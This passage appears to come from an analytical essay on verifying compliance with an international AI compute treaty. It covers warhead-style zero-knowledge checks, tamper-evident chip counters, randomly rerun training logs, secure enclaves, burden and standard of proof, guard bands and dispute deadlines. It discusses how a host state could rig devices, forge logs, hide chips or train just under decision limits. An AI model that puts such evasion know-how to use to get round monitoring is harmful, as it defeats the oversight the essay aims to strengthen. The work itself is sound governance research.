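The host worries that the device has a hidden channel that leaks secrets, while the inspector worries that it has a hidden switch that turns the light green whatever is inside. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston call the host's check certification and the inspector's authentication. The two checks interfere with each other. The host will probably keep the device before an inspection and could tamper with it then. The host will also not want the inspectors to open the device after it has measured a warhead.

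Random selection can help inspectors catch a rigged device. Suppose the host supplies ten supposedly identical devices, and the inspectors choose one at random to use and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one of the ten, there is a 90% chance that it is among the nine. American engineers used a related method for a device they built between 2005 and 2008, buying standard parts without revealing what they were for and choosing among them at random. But the inspectors can never open the device that took the measurement, which is the one they most want to examine.

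### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a warhead test that never records the secret.

Their 2012 paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair. Bob counts again, and if the two totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles. He still does not know that number, because he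 never learned how many marbles were in the tenth pair beforehand.

For warheads, the test uses a beam of neutrons and small detectors in which neutrons leave bubbles that anyone can count. These contain no electronics to rig. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, an earlier paper on the same proposal, set out the procedure in detail:

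1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead, and the host puts it and the warhead to be tested into sealed containers.
2. Both sides agree on a target, for example 1,000 bubbles, which is what a detector would record with nothing in the beam.
3. The inspectors announce the angles and detector positions they want.
4. The host knows the design, so it can calculate how many bubbles each detector should gain. If it expects 380 at one position, it secretly preloads those detectors with about 620.
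5. The host presents the detectors in pairs. For each pair, the inspectors decide which one goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the test object.
6. The operators send the beam through both objects, and the inspectors count the bubbles.

If the two objects match, every detector shows about 1,000 bubbles. The inspectors knew this number in advance, so they learn nothing about the design. To pass off a fake, the host would need to preload the detectors differently for the two objects, but it cannot know which detectors the inspectors will use for each object. It has a 50% chance of guessing right once and about a 3% chance of doing so five times in a row. Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

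The counts vary randomly, typically by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so the inspectors need many detectors. In a simulation where the fake contained lead instead of tungsten, the best test with 60 to 65 detectors missed the fake less than 1% of the time. It also wrongly flagged 5% of genuine objects, which the inspectors would then retest. The 2014 results were also calculations, but Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Sébastien Philippe of Princeton and colleagues have since shown they can compare objects this way.

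The proposal still has problems. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, points out that a match proves only that the objects are alike. Unless the inspectors have good reason to trust the reference warhead, the objects could all be empty containers. A failed test also reveals part of the preload, and with it some of the secret. Even successful tests could leak information if the equipment is slightly misaligned each time, because the small errors add up over many measurements. The reviewers considered the inspectors' late choice one of the more important parts of the proposal, and it does not depend on the type of detector.

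### Counting operations inside the chip

The closest AI equivalent of an attribute test is a tamper-evident counter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed "guarantee processor", separate from but attached to each AI chip, that would count the operations the chip performed for a training run without counting any twice. If someone tried to break in, it would erase its secret keys and permanently blow its own fuses, so inspectors would know that something had happened. For B's run, the counters could add up their totals across all 10,000 chips and report only whether the sum was above 10²⁵. The counting rules would have to be in the software before the run began.

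The proposal recommends open-source designs for the processor so that both sides could study them, but a published design does not prove that the processor in B's data centre follows it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider it infeasible to check the whole structure of an advanced chip after manufacture, except perhaps by destroying it. They are more hopeful about simple devices outside the AI chip, which can use older technology that the two sides could manufacture together.

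### Rerunning a log that B can no longer change

Inspectors can check the developer's records by rerunning segments of a training run. The marble example shows how to stop the developer from preparing only the segments they will ask for. B must first commit to its records by sending the secretariat hashes of the data, the code and each copy of the model saved during training, as well as a hash of each day's logs. The inspectors choose segments at random only after the run is over. *OVIG* (2026) uses the same order in a protocol for checking training that a customer has paid someone else to do. A committee reruns the chosen segments, and the provider is paid only if all of them pass.

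If a fraction f of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding a false one. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance if 0.1% are false. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre, which helps when checking very large runs.

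A rerun may not match exactly, because different chips and software can round numbers differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore requires the hashes of the stored data to match exactly but allows a small tolerance in the recalculated results. The treaty's experts would have to set that tolerance before a dispute, making it loose enough for honest developers to pass but tight enough for a pass to be meaningful evidence.

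Whoever controls the machines used for the rerun might also be able to copy B's model. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, where neither can read the other's data. The facility would report only whether each segment passed and how many operations it took. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

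Cankaya and colleagues have tried to reduce the trust needed at B's site. In their design, a device at the edge of the data centre would hash everything that enters or leaves, and A would receive only the hashes. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, would give B an identical copy of A's signal, so B could confirm that nothing else was getting out. The design has no processor that both sides must trust. They estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but so far the device exists only as a design.

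### Testing a model that the testers cannot see

A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that runs only approved code and keeps its data hidden even from the machine's owner. Some leading AI chips already have a version of this, sold as "confidential computing". In the hacking dispute, B would load its encrypted weights and A its secret tasks into an enclave running a test program they had both approved. The enclave would check the hash of the weights against the one B had submitted at the end of training. It would then run the tasks and release a score without revealing the model to A or the tasks to B.

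This would solve the custody problem that split samples create for AI, but it would make the score harder to interpret. Without reading the record of the test, nobody can tell how far cheating, refusals or software bugs affected a score of 44 out of 100. The treaty could let a few independent specialists read the record inside the facility, but that would bring back some of the risk the enclave was supposed to remove. B would also want proof that A's secret tasks test hacking and do not extract information about the model. Harack and colleagues suggest developing "meta-evaluations" to show that a private test does what its owner claims.

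Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of enclave testing to be available soon. But they warned that existing AI chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, the kind of attacker B would worry about.

### What a panel learns from "above" or "below"

Suppose B's data centre has counters that both sides trust, and its chips performed 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations in the first 30 days and 1.04 × 10²⁵ over all 40. The panel asks whether each total is above 10²⁵ and learns that the 30-day total is below it and the 40-day total is above it. The judges now know that the case depends on whether the last ten days were training, and hardly anything else about B's methods.

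They do not know how large the excess is, though, which matters for the remedy. A 4% excess might deserve a warning, and a 400% excess something much stronger. The panel could ask whether the 40-day total is also above 1.1 × 10²⁵. This is a reasonable question, but if A can keep asking questions like it, B will soon have no secret left:

| Limit (× 10²⁴ FLOP) | Answer | Range A can infer (× 10²⁴ FLOP) |
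|---|---|---|
| 10 | Above | More than 10 |
| 11 | Below | 10 to 11 |
| 10.5 | Below | 10 to 10.5 |
| 10.25 | Above | 10.25 to 10.5 |
| 10.375 | Above | 10.375 to 10.5 |
| 10.4375 | Below | 10.375 to 10.4375 |

After six answers, A knows B's total to within about 0.6%. If A also knows the number of chips and their top speed, it can calculate that the chips averaged between 30.0% and 30.2% of that speed, which B may have wanted to hide. Each question halves the remaining range, so ten more questions would narrow it about a thousandfold.

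The treaty should therefore list the permitted limits in advance and allow one answer for each limit per run. Two or three limits would probably be enough, such as the legal limit, the limit plus a guard band, and a level that counts as a serious breach. If the device relies on a measurement with random error, such as power use, it should measure once and reuse the result. Otherwise A could ask about the same limit a hundred times and use the share of "above" answers to estimate how close B had come to it.

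A red light is less unfair to B than secret intelligence would be, because B has its own logs and can count the operations again. A has more reason to be dissatisfied with a green light, because A can examine only the device.

### How close are these methods to being usable?

Scher and Thiergart concluded in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. The most promising exception was a secure processor fitted to existing chips. They thought engineers could design and test one version of it in less than two years. Those two years have now passed. In mid-2026, Cankaya and colleagues were still calling for a first demonstration of their own device, which differs from the one Scher and Thiergart described.

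Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They thought external devices might take only several months of focused work, while new features inside AI chips would take several years to become common. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. They expect states could get round all three until research advances substantially. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need much less preparation, but their reliability is uncertain.

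These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because a team might well build a device in a few months but would need much longer to convince a rival state that the device is secure.

More recent work has been small in scale. *AIBoMGen* (2026) produces signed and hashed records of training, but its prototype handles only simple models for tables and images. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, including cases where training was hidden within a declared workload of serving customers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power readings alone leave considerable uncertainty, which inspectors can reduce by rerunning the declared work on their own hardware. A panel in late 2026 could use such results to decide what to investigate, but it would be rash to find a state in breach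 based on a device that no hostile government has yet tried to fool.

Better devices would still not detect chips that B has not declared. An information barrier can show that the object in front of it is a warhead, but not that there are no others hidden elsewhere. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude undeclared chips from their design, and Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task. That search depends on chip sales records, satellite images, intelligence and people willing to talk. Inspections of declared sites could help if B later ran a model trained on undeclared chips there, because the inspectors could ask for its training record and B would have none to show.

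## Who must prove what, and with how much certainty?

A missing training record would make B look suspicious, but it would not prove that B broke the treaty. Whether B loses depends partly on the burden of proof, which determines which side loses if nobody can establish a fact, and on the standard of proof, which is how sure the judges have to be.

International courts normally expect a government to prove what it asserts, so if the evidence on B's training run is evenly balanced, A loses. Suresh (2023), in *Re-Calibrating the Standard of Review of Scientific Evidence in WTO Dispute Settlement*, describes how the WTO applies this rule in two steps. The complaining government first makes a prima facie case, one strong enough to win if the other side has no effective answer. The burden then shifts to the defending government, which must refute it. Satellite images and a competent calculation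 would probably give A a prima facie case, so B could not win by staying silent and withholding its logs.

The wording of a treaty can also shift the burden of proof. At the WTO, a government that relies on an exception, such as the one for measures that protect health, has to show that the exception applies. If an AI treaty banned "training" above 10²⁵ FLOP, A might have to prove that B's last ten days were training. If the treaty instead limited all computation on a model "except for serving customers", B would have to prove that it spent those ten days serving customers.

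The WTO is much vaguer about how convincing the evidence must be. Du (2010) points out in *Standard of Review under the SPS Agreement after EC-Hormones II* that the Appellate Body long left the weighing of facts to panels and intervened only when a mistake was bad enough to cast doubt on a panel's good faith. Two panels could therefore require different degrees of certainty without either making a legal error.

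Some regimes expect the inspected party to dispel doubt. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses a systemic risk unless the developer rebuts this, and the IAEA's Board can act on a finding that the Agency is "not able to verify" a state's declaration. Anti-doping rules go further. Athletes are responsible for whatever is in their samples, even if they took it unintentionally, though clear evidence of the substance's source can reduce the penalty, according to *Dietary Supplement and Food Contaminations and Their Implications for Doping Controls*.

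Courts are reluctant to reverse the burden of proof unless a treaty requires it. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina argued that a precautionary approach required Uruguay to prove its mill harmless, and the ICJ disagreed. Iraq shows the danger of a reversed burden. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and let inspectors supervise their destruction. Iraq broke these rules by secretly destroying many of the weapons itself, and it kept poor records, so it could never fully account for them. The United States and Britain treated the gaps as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003, but searchers found no stockpiles.

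### The minefield in the Corfu Channel

The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) in the *Corfu Channel* case concerned a fact that only the accused state was likely to know. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in a channel that the British navy had swept and found safe. By Britain's count, 44 people died and 42 were injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 recently laid mines there.

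Britain had three theories. One was that Albania had laid the mines itself, but Britain hardly tried to prove this, since Albania had no navy. Its main theory was that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's help or consent. A former Yugoslav officer, Karel Kovacic, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two ships in the port of Sibenik a few days before the explosions. The court said his testimony did not show where the ships had laid them, and that such a grave charge required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

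Britain won on its remaining theory, that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them, and had failed to warn the ships. Albania's control over its waters neither proved that it knew nor shifted the burden of proof. But the court accepted that a victim often cannot get direct proof of what happened inside another state's territory, so it let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence. The inferences from that evidence still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

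Some of the indirect evidence was Albania's behaviour. It had watched the channel closely and fired towards British cruisers in May 1946. After the British found the minefield, Albania protested to the United Nations about the minesweeping but not about the mines, and it opened no inquiry. A government that had just learned of a foreign minefield off its coast would probably have reacted differently.

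The other question was whether Albanian lookouts could have seen the operation. The court appointed three naval officers, from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. When their first report seemed inconclusive, the court asked them to visit the area, though the Norwegian was too ill to go. They estimated that laying the mines had taken at least two hours, and the nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore. On a moonless night in January 1949, they sent a small, blacked-out motor ship past St George's Monastery, where Albania had a lookout post. Albanian officials and experts from both sides attended the test. Observers at the monastery heard the ship's engine at 1,800 metres and could see the ship up to about 1,900 metres away.

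The officers concluded that lookouts at three places must have noticed the minelaying if they kept a normal watch in normal weather. Judge Zoričić, one of five who voted against holding Albania responsible, objected that these conditions had not been shown to hold. He argued that nobody knew on which night the ships had come or what the weather had been like. Nor had anyone proved that there was a lookout at Denta Point, the only place from which one would certainly have seen the mines going into the water. The monastery was 2,000 metres from the nearest mine, just beyond the distances in the test, and lookouts there might have seen ships pass without realising what they were doing.

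These are good objections to the visibility test on its own. The majority did not rely on Denta Point, and its case was stronger because the test and Albania's behaviour supported each other. Zoričić thought the behaviour also proved little, because Albania's new government had no experience of diplomacy.

Britain had swept the channel against Albania's wishes, partly to secure the mines before anyone could remove them. The International Court of Justice ruled that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, but it still relied on the minefield as evidence. Britain also refused to hand over naval orders that might have shown whether its ships were spying on the coast, and the court drew no conclusion against Britain for refusing. In the later Canadian aircraft case, the WTO's Appellate Body told panels that they may draw adverse inferences from such a refusal.

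An AI tribunal could treat state B's data centre much as the International Court of Justice treated Albania's waters in the Corfu Channel case. Owning the data centre would not in itself make B guilty, but state A could combine power readings, chip purchases and B's reaction to questions as evidence. The tribunal could also order a test run on B's chips. The treaty would need to give inspectors access, because without it A might be tempted to steal the logs.

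### Fully conclusive, or reasonable grounds?

In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the ICJ built on *Corfu Channel* by requiring "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the accusation. The court required less certainty about quantities in the dispute between Congo and Uganda, where it accepted a range for the number of deaths.

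The Douma investigations used a lower standard, "reasonable grounds", which does not require investigators to rule out every other explanation. This standard seems appropriate for a report that leads to further action by governments, but too low for an order that no one can appeal.

The same tribunal might reasonably apply different standards of proof to a charge that B exceeded a limit by 4% and a charge that B secretly built a forbidden weapon, because the second is much more serious. These standards aren't defined as percentages. Experts who measure a FLOP count can calculate the probability that B exceeded the limit, but someone then has to decide whether that probability is high enough to meet the standard.

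### How far over the limit must a reading be?

Suppose the limit is 10, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors measure a training run at 11.5, with a standard uncertainty of 1.5. This means that the true value has about a 68% chance of being within 1.5 of the reading, if the errors follow a bell curve and the inspectors know nothing else about the run. The chance of a breach is then:

Φ((11.5 − 10) / 1.5) = Φ(1) ≈ 84%

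Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard uncertainties. The formula comes from OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a joint guide by several international measurement organisations.

If the treaty declares a breach whenever the reading is above 10, a reading just over the limit has almost a 50% chance of being wrong. The guide's remedy is to add a guard band to the limit. For 95% confidence, this margin is 1.645 standard uncertainties:

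10 + 1.645 × 1.5 ≈ 12.5

Inspectors with a reading of 11.5 could not declare a breach under this rule. In the guide's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has an uncertainty of 2%, so police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h. To be equally sure that the training run was in breach, inspectors would need a reading of about 14.6.

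A guard band can also lie below the limit. A regulator who wanted to be 95% sure that a run was legal would approve it only if the reading was below about 7.5. If the reading is between 7.5 and 12.5, no one can tell from the measurement with 95% confidence whether the run was legal, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

Anti-doping laboratories apply similar margins through what they call decision limits. The rules appear in the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA)'s *Izšķiršanas robežas apstiprinātā eksogēno sliekšņa vielu daudzuma noteikšanai ar analīzes metodēm* (2020), the Latvian text of a technical document. A newer version has replaced it, according to ONAD Monaco's *WADA publishes four 2022 technical documents for laboratories*. The threshold for salbutamol, an asthma drug, is 1.00 microgram per millilitre of urine. WADA allows laboratories an uncertainty of at most 10%,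 so it adds 1.645 times that amount and rounds up to a decision limit of 1.20. The limit stays at 1.20 even for a laboratory with better equipment, so all athletes face the same rule and know it in advance.

WADA normally treats any amount of salbutamol as an adverse finding if the sample also contains a banned diuretic or another masking agent. An AI treaty could copy this exception by denying the guard band to a state that tampered with a counter or deleted its logs.

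The margin can be much larger when many innocent people take the same test. Everyone has some growth hormone, so a doping test needs a decision limit above which a result counts as positive. *Statistical methodology for age-adjustment of the GH-2000 score detecting growth hormone misuse* describes limits that aim for one false positive in 10,000. A 5% rate would mean 500 false positives for every 10,000 clean athletes.

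For a capability threshold of 50%, a test with 100 tasks has a standard uncertainty of about five points, so a 95% rule would require a score of at least 59. Neither laboratory's corrected score in the hacking dispute was that high. A vague ban on "serious help" has no such limit. *Are doping tests in sports trustworthy?* criticizes bans on any amount of a substance for a similar reason, since a more sensitive laboratory may catch an athlete whom another would clear. With AI models, a laboratory better at elicitation would find more breaches.

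### What did we know before measuring?

The 95% figure covers only measurement error, so it does not include the chance that B forged its logs. It also assumes that the inspectors had no useful information about the run before they measured it. For these reasons 95% is not proof, although *Delta9-THC determination by the EU official method*, a study of tests on hemp, equates it with "beyond reasonable doubt".

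Suppose past inspections suggest that runs like this one have a true value of either 9, which is legal, or 12, which is not, and that only 10% are at 12. Bayes' theorem combines this prior probability with the reading. On the bell curve, a reading of 11.5 is about 3.8 times as likely if the true value is 12 as if it is 9. The odds of a breach were 1 to 9 before the measurement, so they become 3.8 to 9, a probability of about 30%.

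Of 1,000 such runs, 900 would be legal runs at 9 and 100 would be illegal runs at 12. Only a small share of the legal runs would give a reading between 11.4 and 11.6, but because there are so many legal runs, that share is about 12 runs. About five illegal runs would give the same reading, so roughly 30% of the runs with that reading (5 of 17) would be illegal.

Both calculations use a reading of 11.5, and both are arithmetically correct. The 84% calculation assumes beforehand that all true values are equally plausible. The 30% calculation assumes that most runs are legal, and it also rules out values such as 10.5. Under the second set of assumptions, even a reading of 12.5, which is enough for a breach under the 95% rule, would give only about 62%.

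More evidence makes the two answers closer. If four independent measurements average 11.5, the probability is about 98% with no prior information and about 96% with the 10% prior. The measurements must be independent, because four estimates that all use the wrong utilisation figure are little better than one, as the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests showed.

A and B would disagree about the prior. A might point to B's past lies and propose 50%, which gives a result of 79%, while B might propose 1%. A tribunal that chose a higher prior for unpopular states would treat them unequally before hearing the evidence. Once there were enough random inspections, their results would be a fairer basis for the prior. Until then, the experts should probably report the reading, its uncertainty and the ratio of 3.8, and leave the prior to the judges. The judges should not ignore the prior, because that amounts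 to assuming that illegal runs are as common as legal ones.

OIML also notes that wrong decisions are more common when true values tend to lie close to the limit. True values near the limit are likely under an AI treaty, because developers who want the best model they can legally build will train right up to it.

### Which mistake is worse?

A tribunal can accuse an innocent state or miss a real breach. As with the IAEA's alarm levels, a rule that reduces one risk increases the other:

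| Reading needed for a breach | Chance of accusing a legal run of 9 | Chance of catching an illegal run of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | 25% | 91% |
| Above 12.5 | 1% | 37% |
| Above 14.6 | 0.01% | 4% |

If a false accusation does harm F and a missed breach does harm M, a tribunal that wants to minimise expected harm should find a breach when its probability is greater than:

F / (F + M)

If a false accusation and a missed breach are equally bad, the tribunal needs a probability of breach just over 50%. If a false accusation is 19 times as bad, it needs 95%. If a missed breach is about 2.4 times as bad, 30% is enough. The formula doesn't determine how bad each mistake is, but governments can use it to identify what they disagree about.

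The best argument for a strict standard is that a finding of breach may lead to sanctions or even military action, and a wrongly accused state might leave the treaty, ending inspectors' access. Rivals have reasons to exaggerate, and intelligence can be wrong in ways that standard uncertainty estimates do not include, as it was about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. If most states comply, a lenient standard would produce many false findings for each real one, and governments would stop taking them seriously.

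Supporters of a lenient standard can reply that B controls nearly all the evidence and can keep it inconclusive. A state that knows the decision limit can also plan around it. If B trains at 11, it has only about a 16% chance of a reading above 12.5. And if the model could cause an irreversible catastrophe, waiting for 95% certainty may mean acting too late to prevent it.

The argument for a lenient standard is strong if the forbidden model is really that dangerous, but it supports acting early more than declaring B guilty early. Negotiators can also address part of the concern when they choose the limit. If they think the danger starts at 12.5, they can set the limit at 10 and keep the guard band. Better measurement helps even more. If the uncertainty falls from 1.5 to 0.75, a reading of only 11.2 satisfies the 95% rule. The rule then catches a run of 12 about 85% of the time and wrongly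 flags a run of 9 less than once in 500.

### Matching the response to the certainty

A treaty does not have to choose between a breach and no action. If an athlete's salbutamol reading is above the threshold but not above the decision limit, the laboratory reports a negative result and recommends that the authorities take it into account when they plan further tests. An AI treaty could use similar steps:

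| Reading | Legal result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | No breach | Routine monitoring |
| 10 to 12.5 | No finding of breach | B preserves its records and explains; inspectors rerun segments and measure again |
| 12.5 to 14.6 | Breach, unless B refutes the evidence | B stops using the model and accepts closer monitoring |
| Above 14.6 | Breach with high certainty | The parties may order deletion or impose sanctions |

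The tribunal could move a case up or down if it had other evidence, such as a whistleblower's testimony or a record of similar runs. It should also consider how far over the limit B may have gone. Near-certainty that B exceeded the limit by 1% would not justify sanctions, but a 40% chance that B exceeded it tenfold would justify an urgent inspection.

Reversible measures should come first. If B turns out to be innocent, it can start using a frozen model again, but having to delete the model may set it back months. Sealing a copy of the logs disrupts B's work even less than a freeze. For a very dangerous capability, the treaty could allow a temporary freeze when the probability of a breach is much lower than a finding of breach would require, with compensation if the suspicion proves wrong.

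Both sides could abuse the middle step. B might keep training at 11, expecting nothing worse than questions. The secretariat should therefore assess B's runs together. If nine runs average 11 and their errors are independent, the uncertainty of the average is 0.5, which gives about a 98% chance that the true average is above 10. And A might keep making weak accusations to see more of B's data centre. Extra monitoring should end after a fixed period unless it produces new evidence, and its results should go to the secretariat rather than to A.

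## How would a dispute run, and how quickly?

A treaty needs deadlines as well as a standard of proof, because B's chips can keep running while the two governments argue. At 30% utilisation, its 10,000 chips perform about 2.6 × 10²³ operations a day. They could complete a second run at the limit of 10²⁵ FLOP within 39 days. A procedure that takes years, as WTO cases do, would be too slow.

### What the draft treaties provide

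The If Anyone Builds It draft has the most detailed procedure. A government with a concern notifies the other government, the head of the secretariat and the Executive Council. The accused government must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, it can ask the council to adjudicate. The council may tell the secretariat to compile documents and hold closed technical sessions. It may also order a challenge inspection, in which case the host must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware.

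The council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides these questions by majority. The draft doesn't bar the accuser or the accused from voting. It also doesn't provide for an independent expert panel or specify who attends the technical sessions. Both governments must approve the inspectors, so B could grant access to its site on time and then reject every inspector on the list.

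The draft also sets no deadline for the council's ruling, and its deadlines for earlier steps may be too long. MIRI proposes a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which B's chips could reach in less than four days, so B could start and finish a forbidden run before its explanation was due. MIRI concedes in its commentary, *Article XI Dispute Resolution* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies), that the five-day deadline may need to be shortened.

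Scher and colleagues keep the same deadlines in their November 2025 version but change who decides. Their council starts with only the United States and China, and it can act only if both agree. If China accused the United States, the United States could block the inspection and presumably the finding too. Each country can also veto the secretariat's decisions, apparently including an order to pause a training run. The council's only members would be the two parties to the dispute, although MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that it may serve as a "neutral arbitrator".

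The two-country version relies more on prevention. Inspectors from both countries must approve in writing any run above 10²² FLOP, and both governments receive everything the secretariat learns. These measures should prevent many disputes about declared runs, but they help less with hidden runs, where each government would depend mainly on its own intelligence. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling before taking protective actions, but a government has little reason to wait for a ruling that its opponent can block.

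Other proposals contain much less. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes only that governments in dispute negotiate or choose some other peaceful means of settlement. The treaty leaves an enforcement agency and access for independent evaluators to later talks. It could also cause a dispute because it defines FLOP as 32-bit operations without explaining how to convert shorter formats. A developer that trained mostly with 16-bit numbers could argue that it had used hardly any FLOP.

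*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty under which development stops if national AI safety institutes judge a model's risk unacceptable. The institutes would also set the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it. The recommendations include no dispute clause, though one seems necessary. The institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries, so they would have to accept each other's results. If one country's institute cleared a model and another's didn't believe the result, nobody would have the job of settling the disagreement.

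A more recent proposal, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), points to the WTO's binding dispute settlement as a model for AI. However, a government that loses a WTO case can currently block the ruling by appealing it, because the Appellate Body has no members to hear the appeal.

### What MIRI left out of its model

MIRI based its procedure on the chemical weapons ban but omitted some of the ban's most useful parts. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, an accused government has ten days to answer. If the accuser finds the answer inadequate, the Executive Council can have the Director-General set up a group of experts from the staff or, if necessary, from outside. The group examines all available information and submits a factual report. Neither MIRI text has an equivalent.

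The convention also makes an inspection much harder to stop. It goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of the council vote against it on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser and the accused cannot take part in that decision. If a council of 15 split eight to seven against an inspection, it would be stopped under the If Anyone Builds It draft but would go ahead under the chemical weapons rule, which would require 12 votes to stop it. But the chemical weapons rule has never been tested.

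The convention also urges governments to talk to each other before involving anyone else. In a report on the treaty banning all nuclear tests, Open Nuclear Network (2024) argues that governments can build confidence behind the scenes more easily than they can resolve concerns in public. It found that formal requests for clarification create "a very public stage". Under MIRI's proposal, the accuser tells the whole council at once. Weeks of quiet diplomacy would be too long for A while B's chips were running, but a few days would probably be acceptable.

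### A procedure that takes 45 days

Suppose the treaty has a secretariat, a neutral expert with a small team, and a tribunal. A makes its accusation after the 40 days of activity in B's data centre, and B wants to continue the practice stage for another month. The steps marked "new" have no direct precedent in the drafts and treaties above, and the dates after day 6 are guesses about how fast engineers and judges could work.

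| Day | Step | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A sends B and the secretariat its calculation, with the site and dates | MIRI's drafts, but without telling the council yet |
| 1 | B sends hashes of its logs, code and saved models, and may no longer delete any of them | New |
| 2 | B acknowledges the charge, and the secretariat decides whether to pause the disputed model | MIRI's drafts |
| 5 | B explains itself, and the secretariat informs the council | MIRI's drafts |
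| 6 | Inspectors enter the site unless the council has voted to stop them | MIRI's 24 hours, with the chemical weapons voting rule |
| 7–21 | A's and B's engineers count the operations with the neutral expert | Joint statements in national courts |
| 24–31 | Both governments comment on the expert's draft | WTO expert review groups |
| 35 | The expert issues the finding, with any dissents | Chemical weapons inspections |
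| 45 | The tribunal rules on the law, and the council then decides how to respond | Deadline is new |
| Later | Either side may ask to reopen the case | International Court of Justice |

The evidence freeze comes before B's explanation because B could otherwise edit its logs to match. B would send only hashes, so it would have no good reason to refuse.

By day 5, both governments know they disagree about what "training run" means. The tribunal can hear that question while the engineers are still counting, which might save several weeks.

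Rerunning parts of the work would probably take the engineers longest. Suppose B saved a copy of its model every ten minutes and the engineers reran 300 of the segments between copies. That would probably expose B if 1% of its records were false. The reruns would take 50 hours on 10,000 chips of the same type, or three weeks on 1,000. The secretariat would need about 1,500 trusted chips to finish in two weeks. Shorter segments would be quicker to rerun, but B would have to store more copies. Saving one every ten minutes for 40 days would already produce 5,760 copies, or nearly 3 million gigabytes for a model with 250 billion parameters.

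Suppose the expert reports 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the 40 days, with a standard uncertainty of 2%. A guard band for 95% confidence puts the decision limit at about 1.034 × 10²⁵, so B's total is just over it. One member of the expert's team thinks the uncertainty is 3%, which would raise the decision limit to 1.051 × 10²⁵ and clear B. An outside specialist checks the disputed calculation and supports the 2% figure, and the council receives all three opinions.

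On day 45 the tribunal rules that the practice stage was training. B has therefore broken the treaty, but only slightly. The council orders it to delete every copy of the model saved after day 38 of the run, when the total was about 9.8 × 10²⁴. B loses two days of work and keeps a legal model. Inspectors cannot be certain that B has no hidden copy, a weakness of any order to delete software.

Half a year later, an engineer who has left B reveals that another site used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate unpublished synthetic data for the same model. A should be able to reopen the case. The ICJ can revise a judgment if a party discovers a decisive fact that neither it nor the court knew about, as long as the party was not negligent and applies within six months of the discovery and ten years of the judgment. An AI treaty could apply the same test to both sides, since B might also find an error in the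 count.

If B refuses to send the hashes or admit the inspectors, the procedure should get shorter so that B doesn't gain time by refusing. The expert could report by day 21 on the outside evidence alone, and the tribunal could draw an adverse inference from the refusal.

A dispute about a model's abilities could follow the same steps, with joint testing in place of the joint count. The preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after the model did, so two weeks looks long enough for a first answer, though perhaps not for thorough elicitation.

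### Should training stop in the meantime?

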